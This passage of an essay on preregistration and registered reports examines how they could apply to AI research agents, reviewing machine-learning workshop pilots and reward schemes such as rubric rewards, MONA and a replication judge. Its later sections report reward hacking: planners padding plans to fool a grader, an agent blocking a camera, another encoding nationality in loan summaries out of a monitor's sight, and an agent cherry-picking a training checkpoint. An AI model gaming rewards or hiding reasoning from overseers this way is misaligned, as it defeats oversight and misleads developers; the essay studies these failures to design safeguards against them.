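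Requiring preregistration may do more harm than good even when it prevents manipulation. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, model researchers who choose both a study design and whether to manipulate the findings. A journal could prevent manipulation by accepting only preregistered experiments and no observational studies, which are easier to manipulate. They find that when experiments are costly for researchers, the journal should instead tolerate some manipulated results, presumably because the stricter rule would deter too many useful studies.

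That argument depends on the researcher having to put in the time and money. An AI agent doesn't have to spend years on an experiment or raise the money for it, so a strict rule wouldn't discourage it in the same way. The developer pays for the computing and can decide whether a cheaper, less reliable study would do. The extra cost of a plan is likely to be trivial for small experiments, but for a large training run the developer faces much the same choice as the journal.

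### Whether fixing a plan improves a study

These models assume that a researcher already has a hypothesis to test. Some critics of preregistration think this leaves out the harder problem of developing a good theory. In *Is preregistration worthwhile?* (2020), Aba Szollosi, David Kellen and colleagues argue that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model closely matches the theory behind it. If a theory predicts only that two groups will differ somehow, a significant difference is little evidence that the theory is right, whether or not the test was preregistered. They also see little reason to expect preregistration to lead researchers to better theories.

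In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Berna Devezer, Danielle Navarro and colleagues (2021) show that a test chosen after looking at the data can be valid if the calculation accounts for how the researcher chose it. Reformers often say that such a test is invalid. Suppose that a researcher sees which of two groups did better and then tests whether that group is really better, using an α of 5 percent. If there is no difference, she will wrongly find one 10 percent of the time. She can correct this by using 2.5 percent instead, even without having planned the test in advance.

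Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, develop corrections of this kind for economists who depart from their plans. When they applied them to a study of how more sleep affects the urban poor, the correction made either no difference or an economically significant one, depending on the reason for the departure. So researchers can change their plan and still produce a valid analysis, but only if the reader knows why they changed it.

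Daniel Lakens defends preregistration on narrower grounds in *The value of preregistration for psychological science* (2019). He argues that a plan lets other people judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to contradict the prediction if the prediction was wrong. He does not claim that a plan makes a study better. If a researcher measured 20 independent outcomes and reported the best, she had a 64 percent chance of a significant result even if there was no effect. Her test was not severe, but readers could see that only from a record made in advance.

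This answers Devezer and colleagues fairly well. The corrections they describe are valid, but a sceptical reader can apply them only by knowing how the researcher chose the analysis, which the researcher may not say or remember. It does not answer Szollosi and colleagues, because a severe test of a hypothesis that follows from no theory is still a poor use of time. Stage 1 review of a registered report partly meets their objection, but preregistration alone does not.

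Other people could measure severity directly with an AI agent, because they can rerun it on different data, which is impossible with a human researcher. A developer can give an agent 1,000 copies of a data set, each with the treatment labels randomly shuffled so that no real effect remains, and count how often it claims to find one. If it does so 180 times, its real α is 18 percent, whatever its papers report. This figure covers every choice the agent makes, including choices that no plan would have mentioned.

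The measurement works only if the shuffled data look realistic and the agent treats them the same as real data. It takes a lot of compute if each analysis involves training a model. It doesn't measure whether the hypothesis was worth testing, so a design reward would still need judges who can recognise a weak theory.

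## Attempts to use preregistration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have run a few small trials of registered reports and preregistration. Their field also rewards outcomes, because a paper that beats the best previous benchmark score is easier to publish than one that falls short. Many AI research agents run the same kind of experiments, so the obstacles in these trials are likely to matter for agents too.

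### Workshops that accepted papers before the experiments

In 2019 the organisers of a workshop at a computer-vision conference asked whether researchers in their field should preregister experiments. *ICCV workshop on pre-registration in computer vision* is a short account by Alex Hernández-García, who presented a preregistered paper there and later helped organise a follow-up workshop.

A full pilot followed at NeurIPS in December 2020. Its organisers, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, argued in *The pre-registration experiment* (2020) that machine learning relies too heavily on performance as a proxy for scientific progress, and that researchers leave out negative results, so other groups unknowingly repeat the same failures. In the pilot, reviewers accepted papers before the authors ran the experiments. The organisers called this preregistration, though other fields would call it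 a registered report.

*Pre-registration in a nutshell* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, 2021) sets out the rules for a second NeurIPS workshop. Authors submitted proposals of up to five pages by 19 September, heard the decision on 22 October, and had until early May to submit their results. The equivalent of Stage 1 therefore took about five weeks, compared with several months at a typical journal.

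The second review was less strict than a journal's. Reviewers checked only that the authors had made a good-faith attempt to complete the experiments they had proposed. The call for papers included an instruction to aim for conclusive results, but it set no standard for statistical power and required no outcome-neutral checks. A failure caused by a bug in the code could have passed as a negative result.

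PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, the published proceedings of the pilot, contains 23 finished papers. The contents list doesn't show how many proposals the organisers accepted. But authors presented eight proposals as talks, and seven of those titles reappear among the finished papers, so most of these authors seem to have completed their work.

For the 2021 NeurIPS pre-registration workshop, the organisers accepted ten proposals. Their submission numbers run as high as 29, so the organisers may have rejected about two thirds of the submissions. At least three of the ten led to finished papers, according to *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), an entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp.

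In the NeurIPS abstract for the second workshop, the organisers called the 2020 pilot successful. The share of negative results would be a better test, but they don't appear to have published it. They opened the 2021 workshop by summarising positive and negative results from earlier years, but the abstract of that talk, NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), gives no figures. Anyone could still count the negative results, because the organisers posted both the 2020 proposals and the finished papers. The count would need a comparison group, such as ordinary workshop papers from the same year, and self-selection would complicate it, as it does in psychology.

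### Why AI journals and conferences have held back

Odd Erik Gundersen, a computer scientist at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, checked the author guidelines of the twenty top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. He also looked through *Royal Society Open Science*, which does offer them, and found none on AI.

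His column is undated, but he probably wrote it around 2020 or 2021, because he counted just over 250 journals across all fields that had adopted registered reports. No one seems to have repeated the survey. The clearest change since then is that *Nature* decided in 2026 to consider registered reports in every field, so AI researchers can submit them to at least one prominent journal.

Gundersen thinks the format suits only part of AI research. It doesn't help theorists, or researchers who run experiments to find a hypothesis rather than test one. An extra round of review also slows researchers down in a field where they compete to publish new ideas first. AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, where each paper has one deadline and one review cycle. A conference with several cycles could review the plan in one and the results in another, but if the researchers missed the last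 deadline, the conference would have a plan and no findings.

The NeurIPS workshops avoided the deadline problem by presenting proposals at the conference and publishing finished papers in a separate volume months later. Authors who never finished didn't appear in that volume. The workshops also posted proposals publicly, which gives authors some evidence that they had an idea first but also lets a faster group copy it.

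Gundersen rejects the other excuses he considers. An earlier survey of his found that 81 percent of papers at top AI conferences were experimental, so he doesn't accept that AI research is mostly theoretical. He also doesn't accept that it is already rigorous enough, because other researchers have failed to reproduce many recent results on recommender systems and have cast doubt on many in deep reinforcement learning. He concludes that he can't build a case against registered reports and that AI journals should offer them, but he doesn't recommend them to conferences, where most AI research appears.

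### A template for predictive models

Preregistration needs no reviewers, so researchers can adopt it without waiting for a journal or conference. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapted it for studies that try to predict an outcome as accurately as possible.

Researchers usually split the data for such a study into three parts. They fit several models to the training data, choose one using the validation data, and use the test data once to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new cases. If they adjust the model after seeing the test score, the next score will tend to be too high.

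If a model is right 80 percent of the time, its measured accuracy on a test set of 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A researcher who tests 20 equally good versions and reports the best would gain about 2.4 points if the versions' errors were independent. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but a point or two can be enough to claim a new best result.

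Researchers can also choose a version of the problem that makes the model look good. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how many times people will re-post something on social media. A model that predicts only whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be right nearly 100 percent of the time, because very few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35 percent of the variation. A researcher who tried both might report only the first result.

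The template has 14 questions in two parts. Before training any model, researchers record the research question, the outcome, the predictors, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare against. After choosing a model, but before testing it, they record how they trained it, whether they have already used the test data, and any changes to the first part. Leaving the second part until then lets them explore during training.

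Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the template in 90-minute sessions. The students had to use a 2016 survey to predict depression among American teenagers, choosing from 12 possible measures of it. Before the session they received training data with shuffled outcomes, so they could get to know the variables without learning which ones predicted depression.

One student registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average, later decided that the most common answer would work better, and kept to the plan. Several others wrote down options they might try and had to be reminded to commit to one. The researchers then asked what the students would do if the test accuracy was lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan, and three described steps that involved returning to the test data.

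Five of the six students saw some benefit in the template, but they all came from one university and the study had no comparison group. The reminders may have helped as much as the template, and a website that stores plans wouldn't send them. Two of the students pointed out that others might not notice if a researcher registered a plan and then ignored it. One of them suggested logging each step with a time stamp.

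Hofman and colleagues expect the template to help most where researchers can't easily collect new data. If a company uses a model every day, new cases will eventually expose an inflated test score.

### Experiments on AI agents

Some researchers now use language models as participants in behavioural experiments, either as stand-ins for people or to study how the models themselves behave. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) lists about 30 choices that a researcher could adjust in such experiments until the wanted result appears, and proposes a preregistration template to limit them. The table gives some examples.

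| Choice | How a researcher could exploit it | What the template requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | Keep the models that show the effect | Exact versions and settings, and which models she tried during development |
| Prompt wording | Reword the prompt until the effect appears | The full text, and how many versions she tried |
| Refusals and unusable answers | Drop or retry the ones that spoil the result | A rule fixed in advance |
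| Outcome measure and statistical test | Try several and report the best | The main outcome, the test and how she will interpret it |
| Checks on other models or prompts | Report only the checks that succeed | A complete list in advance, and all the results |

To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment.

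On the scale she used, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 results ran from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could therefore choose a defensible version and report strong anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. The researcher could even report consistent results from three models, which would look like a robustness check.

Some of this spread must reflect real differences, since nine models need not behave alike on five questions. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and makes no claim about whether language models show anchoring. The exercise shows how much freedom researchers have to select their results, but not how often they do so.

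### Whether cheap experiments need a plan

The main objection to preregistration in machine learning is that researchers work by trial and error and can run many experiments cheaply. Vaccaro quotes Horton, Filippas and Manning, who argued in 2023 that when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". She replies that the cost of recruiting people used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, and that a plan now has to do so. She compares this with systematic reviews, which researchers now commonly register in advance even though reanalysing published studies costs almost nothing.

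Selective reporting can mislead readers by presenting a chance result as a real effect. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts, none of which has any real effect, and one gives a significant result by luck. If she registers that prompt and collects fresh responses, it has only a 5 percent chance of giving a significant result again. This kind of error is easy to catch when experiments are cheap, since the second run costs another dollar and a sceptical reader could pay for it.

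But suppose the effect is real for four of the 20 prompts and absent for the rest. The researcher can pick one of the four, register it, and confirm the effect almost every time. If she then claims that language models in general show the effect, she will be wrong, and anyone who reruns her code will get the same misleading result. Readers could discover the problem only by testing other prompts or learning about the 16 that don't show the effect.

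When experiments are quick and easy to run, a time-stamped plan for one version isn't enough. The more useful parts of Vaccaro's template are the history of earlier attempts and the rule that researchers who test several versions must list them all beforehand and report every result. She accepts that a dishonest researcher could lie about earlier attempts, but a complete log of an AI agent's work would include them.

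The other half of the objection, that the work is exploratory, is stronger. Researchers can rarely predict the best hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training a model. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggest that researchers could instead register the range they will search or the method they will use to choose. Vaccaro's template similarly allows decisions that depend on early results if researchers write the rule in advance. For example, they could plan to add context to the prompt if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20 percent.

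Neither approach would help a researcher who finds unexpected behaviour. She would have to report it as exploratory and test it again under a fixed plan, which is a small burden when a test costs a dollar but may be prohibitive when it means training a large model. Yet Bell and Kampman argue that rising computing costs also favour registered reports, because authors get reviewers' comments before they spend the money. So a new test under a fixed plan suits small experiments, and advance review makes more sense for large ones.

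### Proposals for a promise to publish

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that conferences offer authors a contract modelled on registered reports. The conference would promise, before any results exist, to publish the paper. AI agents would check the finished paper against the plan and the experimental records, and people would decide whether the question mattered and whether any departures from the plan were justified.

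The proposal follows from a model in which authors choose between exploratory work and work designed to win acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick judgements based on surface signs of quality. In the paper's numerical example, careful reviewers accept 65 percent of exploratory papers and 45 percent of the others, and quick reviewers reverse these rates. Exploratory work also takes more effort to produce, so authors do better to aim for acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are quick. If a contract halved the effect of quick reviewing on authors' choices, that threshold would rise to a half.

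The numbers are illustrative, and Liu and colleagues did not simulate the contract or try it at a conference. The contract would remove the incentive to produce striking results, but a polished plan can mislead a quick reviewer as easily as a polished paper can.

They also want conferences to reserve some places for projects that are technically sound but uncertain to succeed. Reviewers would check that each project met a minimum standard without having to rank its likely impact, and a lottery could decide which ones received scarce help such as mentoring. This would partly address Gross and Bergstrom's worry that reviewers of plans favour cautious studies. Theorists and researchers doing open-ended work would have a different contract, based on milestones.

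An earlier proposal concerns AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. In an undated forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher suggests a registry linked to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the result. Researchers could then avoid repeating one another's failures, and automated researchers might one day use thousands of small negative results to forecast how AI systems will behave.

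Scher ultimately argues against the idea. A failed experiment provides almost no evidence unless the people who ran it were competent, so someone would have to review the work, and the best reviewers may have better uses for their time. Some AI safety research is private and would never enter the registry. Researchers might also be committed to publishing dangerous results, and gaps in the registry could hint to outsiders which topics others were keeping quiet. He prefers cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

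Outcome-neutral checks would partly address the worry about competence. AI agents could also make negative results much easier to write up, but they would produce many more negative results, and competent reviewers would be even harder to find.

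## Training AI models on the quality of research plans

Rewarding an AI research agent for its plans requires scoring thousands of them. Human reviewers are too slow and expensive for most of that work, so researchers have tried using language models as judges. Three recent projects each tested part of this idea using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely.

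### Rubrics taken from published papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans without running the experiments. They argue that experiments are too slow and costly to provide the training feedback, and that trial and error in medicine raises ethical problems. An academic adviser can often find the faults in a student's plan before the work begins, and the researchers wanted a model to do the same.

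A language model wrote up to three research goals from each published paper used for training. For each goal, it also wrote a reference solution summarising the paper's approach and a rubric listing the requirements a good plan should meet. A second model cut each rubric from 15 items to ten and kept the best goal from each paper. The instructions ruled out trivial items and numerical results that no planner could predict. This produced 6,872 machine-learning goals for training, all from papers accepted at two leading conferences, and similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

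One goal was to design a system that rewrites the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. About half of its rubric items repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. The other half cover features the goal doesn't mention, such as learning by trial and error and a rule for when to stop revising.

The planner was Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, and it saw only the goal. The grader was a frozen copy of the same model from before training, and it also saw the rubric and the reference solution. For each rubric item, the grader looked for breaches of seven general guidelines, which cover faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws, weak justification and needless cost. An item counted as satisfied only if the grader found no breach. The score was

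reward = share of rubric items satisfied − penalty

where the penalty was 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or broke the required format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfied seven of ten items earned 0.7, or −0.3 if it was too long. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans grew much longer in early experiments. A longer plan is more likely to touch on every item, and language models tend to favour long answers when they act as judges.

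The same model can both plan and grade because the hidden rubric makes grading easier. For example, checking whether a plan has a stopping rule is easier than thinking to include one. The planner wrote eight plans for each goal, and training reinforced those that scored better than the rest of the group, so the planner would learn little from a grader that passed almost every plan. The initial graders were too lenient, so the researchers instructed the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before marking it.

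### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time. Its plans scored 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 7.3 for the untrained model's.

| Criterion | Comparisons won by the trained model |
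|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements of the goal | 77% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73% |
| Soundness | 73% |
| Clear to execute | 44% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36% |

The trained model's plans were more thorough but harder to carry out. That difficulty would be a serious fault in a registered report, which binds its authors to the plan.

The experts also agreed less about individual plans than one might infer from the 70 percent. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's plan for two. If each expert had independently favoured the trained model with probability 0.7 for every goal, the expected counts would be about 34 and 3. Tied scores may have reduced the number of unanimous verdicts, but the counts give little sign that the experts could agree on which plans had improved. Reviewers of papers and grants have similar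 trouble agreeing.

Three stronger language models voted on the same pairs, and their majority verdict agreed only modestly with the expert consensus (Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Only the model judges assessed the plans in medicine and the other sciences. The abstract reports gains there of 12 to 22 percent over the untrained model, while the results section reports 10 to 15 percent for models tested across the three sets of goals. A model trained on medical goals also improved by 15 percent on machine-learning goals and by 17.5 percent on the preprints, where it did better than the model trained on preprints. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned what makes a research plan good in general. It may also have learned what language models in general rate highly. The expert study is evidence against that second explanation, but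 only for machine learning.

### How the planner exploited its grader

Goel and colleagues used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to check whether the plans were exploiting the frozen grader. The stronger judge's scores played no part in the rewards. The frozen grader's scores kept rising during training, but after about 120 steps the stronger judge's scores stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect was fooling the frozen grader. The frozen grader also rated the plans as increasingly cost-efficient, while the stronger judge rated them as less so, as the human experts later did.

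Goel and colleagues stopped training the machine-learning model at step 100, before the scores diverged. A company training the most capable model available would have no stronger model to act as judge, so the researchers say human experts would have to do the checking.

They also trained a much smaller model with parts of the method removed. The table shows how many rubric items its plans satisfied according to the stronger judge.

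| Version | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| Small model before training | 12.0% |
| Trained to imitate the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Full method, with the 30B model as grader | 29.7% |
| Without the goal-specific rubrics | 20.9% |
| Without the seven general guidelines | 19.8% |
| Without the second model's filtering of goals and rubrics | 28.8% |
| The reference solutions themselves | 24.1% |

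Training the model to imitate solutions made it worse, because the model picked up their style and began to miss even requirements stated in the goal. The specific rubrics and the general guidelines both helped, while filtering added little.

The last row is the most surprising, because a small model's plans scored higher than summaries of published research. Goel and colleagues explain that the model that wrote the summaries left out important details. The score therefore depends heavily on how detailed a plan is. Detail also matters in a Stage 1 manuscript, but a detailed plan can still describe a weak experiment.

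### What the rubrics may have inherited

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the plans, so the study did not test the experts' prediction that the trained model's plans would lead to better results.

The rubrics may also carry publication bias into the reward. The planner is scored without any results of its own, but the results of earlier research can affect its score. The model that wrote each rubric had read the finished paper, and the grader had a summary of the solution that worked. A researcher who tried another approach to the same goal and found that it failed probably never published, so no rubric rewards a plan for testing whether that approach works. In the documentation example, trial-and-error learning had become a requirement, though it was one group's answer to the problem.

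How much this matters is unknown. The experts rated 84 percent of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, so most items were not quirks of a single paper. But the experts know the same published literature. The seven guidelines also omit statistical power, outcome-neutral checks and what a null result would mean, all of which are central to Stage 1 review.

Stage 1 plans from registered reports would be a better source of training data because they predate the results. But there are too few to replace the current data. Chambers and Tzavella counted 483 finished reports, only about a fourteenth of the number of machine-learning goals.

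### Rewarding each step on a forecast

A research agent makes many decisions after it has written a plan, and rewarding the final result can corrupt any of them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking that takes several steps, where reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer would not want. For example, a research agent might choose a weak baseline early in a study and later report a large gain over it, though each step could look reasonable by itself.

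Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each step so as to maximise

reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the second term:

reward for this step + the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule. Under ordinary training, the reported gain would reinforce the choice of a weak baseline. Under MONA it can't, because the agent has already received its whole reward for that choice by the time the gain is reported. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the trick, as long as it doesn't favour weak baselines.

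Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial settings, with the same rewards for each step.

| Setting | Task | After ordinary training | After MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write tests for a coding problem, then code that passes them | Correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass | Lower training reward, but better code on hidden tests |
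| Loan applications | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the new text | Rewritten text that hinted at nationality | Decisions about as accurate as possible without knowing nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole on a small grid, watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

The first setting is the closest to research, since an agent that writes its own tests can make them easy, just as a scientist can choose an easy benchmark. The overseer scored the tests for correctness and ignored how much of the problem they covered, so even a poor forecast was enough. The model started with an instruction to program badly, which left room for training to improve it but makes the setting less natural.

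In the loan setting, the researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always indicated the right decision and cash flow indicated it 70 percent of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, without mentioning nationality in its reasoning. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

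The penalty may not have taught the agent to hide its reasoning. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the agent still used the hidden version. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The setting is good evidence that a reward for accurate decisions can produce hidden reasoning, but weaker evidence about the effect of a monitor.

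MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding setting, an agent could recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers without solving the problem. An agent could also make a step sound more useful than it is. A whole research plan would count as one large step, so MONA alone would not protect a developer from polished but unsound plans. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but the overseer has to judge many more.

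Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to lower performance, because an agent won't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. Their example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. The same loss occurs in Gross and Bergstrom's model, where reviewers of plans reject a hypothesis that only its author believes. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They intend it for agents whose tricks people can no longer detect.

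### When results leak into the forecast

The benefit depends on keeping later results out of the overseer's forecast. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish each application and used the accuracy of its decision as the forecast. The agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen model responded to the tone. The reward hacking returned even though the agent optimised only one step at a time.

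They describe several ways to build the forecast. The safest and most restrictive is to ask whether a step would help the overseer finish the task personally. Asking whether the step looks useful allows more freedom. A team of researchers or a prediction market could also do the forecasting, but traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would reward the trick without understanding it. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real outcome and bases the reward on it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

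The same problem would affect a forecast of research results. If a judge rewarded plans for being likely to produce a significant result, plans with many outcome measures and a flexible analysis would score well, because they are likely to produce one. A reward for study design would need to be based on a forecast of how informative the study will be, whatever its result.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up the grid experiment by training the overseer too. Its baseline is the original project's published data for a neural-network version of the agent. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

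Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two simple classifiers trained on example runs. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating. The agent's reward was the difference between the two. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original project, and most settings were run only once. Heath points out that an agent that has barely learned to push a box has little chance to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show that a learned overseer is safe.

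Heath sees the same choice in automated science. An overseer that rewards statistical significance brings back the incentive to p-hack, but one that rewards only compliance with a preregistered plan may be too restrictive for an agent to discover anything. The grid experiment can't show whether compliance-only rewards are too restrictive, because its low success rate may come from the short training or the crude classifiers.

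### Judging a finished replication

Rubrics for plans and forecasts of steps don't check whether an agent did the study it described. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, rewarded agents for finished work. Their task set, Replica, has 310 results figures from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. An agent receives a paper with one figure removed and has one hour, using one-seventh of a powerful graphics chip, to redo the experiment and produce the figure. If the original experiment was too large, the agent must run the most faithful smaller version it can.

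For each task, a language model wrote a rubric without seeing the missing figure, so that the marking would not depend on details such as the range of an axis. The agent never saw the rubric. A coding agent running GPT-5.5 then spent ten minutes examining the work, including the code, a full record of what the agent had done and the original figure. It gave a score between 0 and 1 on each of five criteria, which the researchers averaged:

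- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed instructions and did not cheat

Falck and colleagues trained Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters, on 242 of the tasks. Faraday delegates most of the programming to a much larger model. By the judge's scores, it beat two commercial coding agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 73 percent of the machine-learning tasks it had trained on and on 60 percent of the 68 tasks from other sciences that it hadn't seen. On those new tasks, its average score was 6 percent higher than Claude's and 8 percent higher than GPT-5.5's.

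Some of the differences are ones a Stage 2 reviewer would look for. In one task, a neural network had to learn to produce a regular signal, and training failed at first. The GPT-5.5 agent used the network's starting values and extra training targets to steer it towards the answer, then selected a saved version that showed the desired result. Faraday stopped its coding tool from building the network by hand and found a way to train it properly. But the researchers chose their examples from the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest, so these cases don't show how often the other agents took shortcuts.

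To compare the judge with people, Falck and colleagues asked 19 researchers to rank attempts at ten tasks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, a tau of 0.19 means two rankings order about 60 percent of pairs the same way.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |
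| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and human experts | 0.19 | 60% |
| Judge without task-specific rubrics and human experts | 0.15 | 58% |

The researchers had chosen tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. Where the judges ordered a pair differently, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63 percent of the time, which could be chance. The rubric made the judge more consistent, so that three runs gave as steady a score as eight runs of the simpler judge, but this doesn't mean its scores were more accurate.

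In a second study, experts ranked Faraday above both rivals in 29 of 41 cases. The study included only cases in which the judge had already given Faraday a lead of at least 0.2, so it can't show that experts prefer Faraday on average.

Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole attempt afterwards may give agents less opportunity to cheat than a fixed test, which they can learn to manipulate. Farquhar and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, because judging by results rewards any trick the judge misses. Faraday's judge reads the code and the record as well as the figure, so it can catch many tricks, including hard-coded results. But because it divides credit among the agent's steps after seeing the whole attempt, the steps that set up a missed trick would share the reward, which MONA prevents.

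### How a null result would score

None of these experiments reproduces a whole registered report.

| Part of a registered report | Goel and colleagues | MONA | Faraday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge scores the plan before the work | Yes | One step at a time | No |
| Judge can't see the results | Yes, but the rubric comes from a published paper | Yes, for the forecast | No |
| Author revises the plan after comments | No | No | No |
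| Someone carries out the study | No | Yes, in artificial tasks | Yes, usually on a smaller scale |
| Judge compares the work with the plan | No | No | Yes, with the published method |
| A sound null result earns full reward | No results to reward | Not tested | Probably not |

With MONA, a null result could not reduce the reward for earlier steps, but the reward for the final step could still depend on the result. In the coding setting, the final reward was the share of tests the code passed. If a developer kept an equivalent reward for a research agent's final step, the agent would still have a reason to report a positive result.

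Faraday's reward is further from a registered report, because two of its five criteria concern the result. An agent that repeats an experiment faithfully, uses its budget well and honestly reports that the effect did not appear could get full marks on three criteria and none for matching the figure or supporting the claim. It would then score 0.6, less than an agent that scores 0.7 on all five.

Falck and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing well-known, highly cited papers. They say that a larger collection would include results that don't replicate, and would need judges that can recognise such results and agents that report them honestly. Faraday failed to reproduce several results that the team trusts, so its failures are weak evidence against a paper. A judge would need something like an outcome-neutral check to tell a false claim from a botched experiment.

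Falck and colleagues also tested whether Faraday could go beyond copying. They had a language model alter each of ten published figures twice, once by changing the data set and once by changing the claim, usually to its opposite. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 variants, though the researchers caution that they never checked the judge against people on these tasks. One original figure showed that a correction step in Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, prevents unstable training. The altered version showed that the step was unnecessary. If the original paper was right, an agent that ran the experiment honestly would get results that contradict the altered figure, and it could lose marks for reporting them.

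## A commitment scheme for scoring AI research agents

A developer could combine the parts that these projects tried separately. One judge would score an agent's plan before the work begins, another would check the work against the plan, and the reward would not depend on what the agent found. The experimental design step needs particular attention. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have been slow to examine how agents get from a hypothesis to an experiment that can test it. Some agent hypotheses sound scientific but don't imply any experiment that could test them.

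*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest working system, brain-imaging software that stops an AI agent from reporting findings that fail a fixed set of checks. A language model first turns a research question into a plan that names the outcome, the expected direction of the effect, the groups, the control variables and the number of tests. Before reading the outcome data, the software locks the plan and computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Ordinary code then runs the analysis and applies five checks. The effect must survive correction for every test the agent tried, and it must appear again in a separate group of people. The study must have enough power and must account for differences between scanners or sites, and at least 60 percent of reasonable alternative analyses must agree.

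Wei and colleagues tested the system on 150 claims they had deliberately built with flaws. It let through at most 3 percent, compared with 23 to 38 percent for four other ways of deciding what to report. Language-model judges did worst when the patients and the healthy participants came mostly from different scanning sites. They approved most of these claims even though they had access to the evidence of the problem. This is a good reason to use ordinary code for any check that can be written as a rule. The strictest version of the system also withheld 59 percent of the claims that the published literature supports, although most of those failed to replicate in the separate data.

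CONFIRM's checks work only for positive findings. An honest null result from a large study would fail the first check because the effect wasn't significant, and the software would label the claim "fragile", the same label it would give a flawed one. An agent trained to pass these checks would still have a reason to avoid null results.

### The six steps

The scheme keeps CONFIRM's locked plan and adds a reward that an agent can earn in full with a null result. Nobody has built or tested the complete scheme.

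| Step | What happens | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploration | The agent experiments freely on one set of data, and the environment logs every run | Wei and colleagues, Vaccaro |
| 2. Plan | The agent files a time-stamped plan that it can't alter unnoticed | Registered reports, Wei and colleagues |
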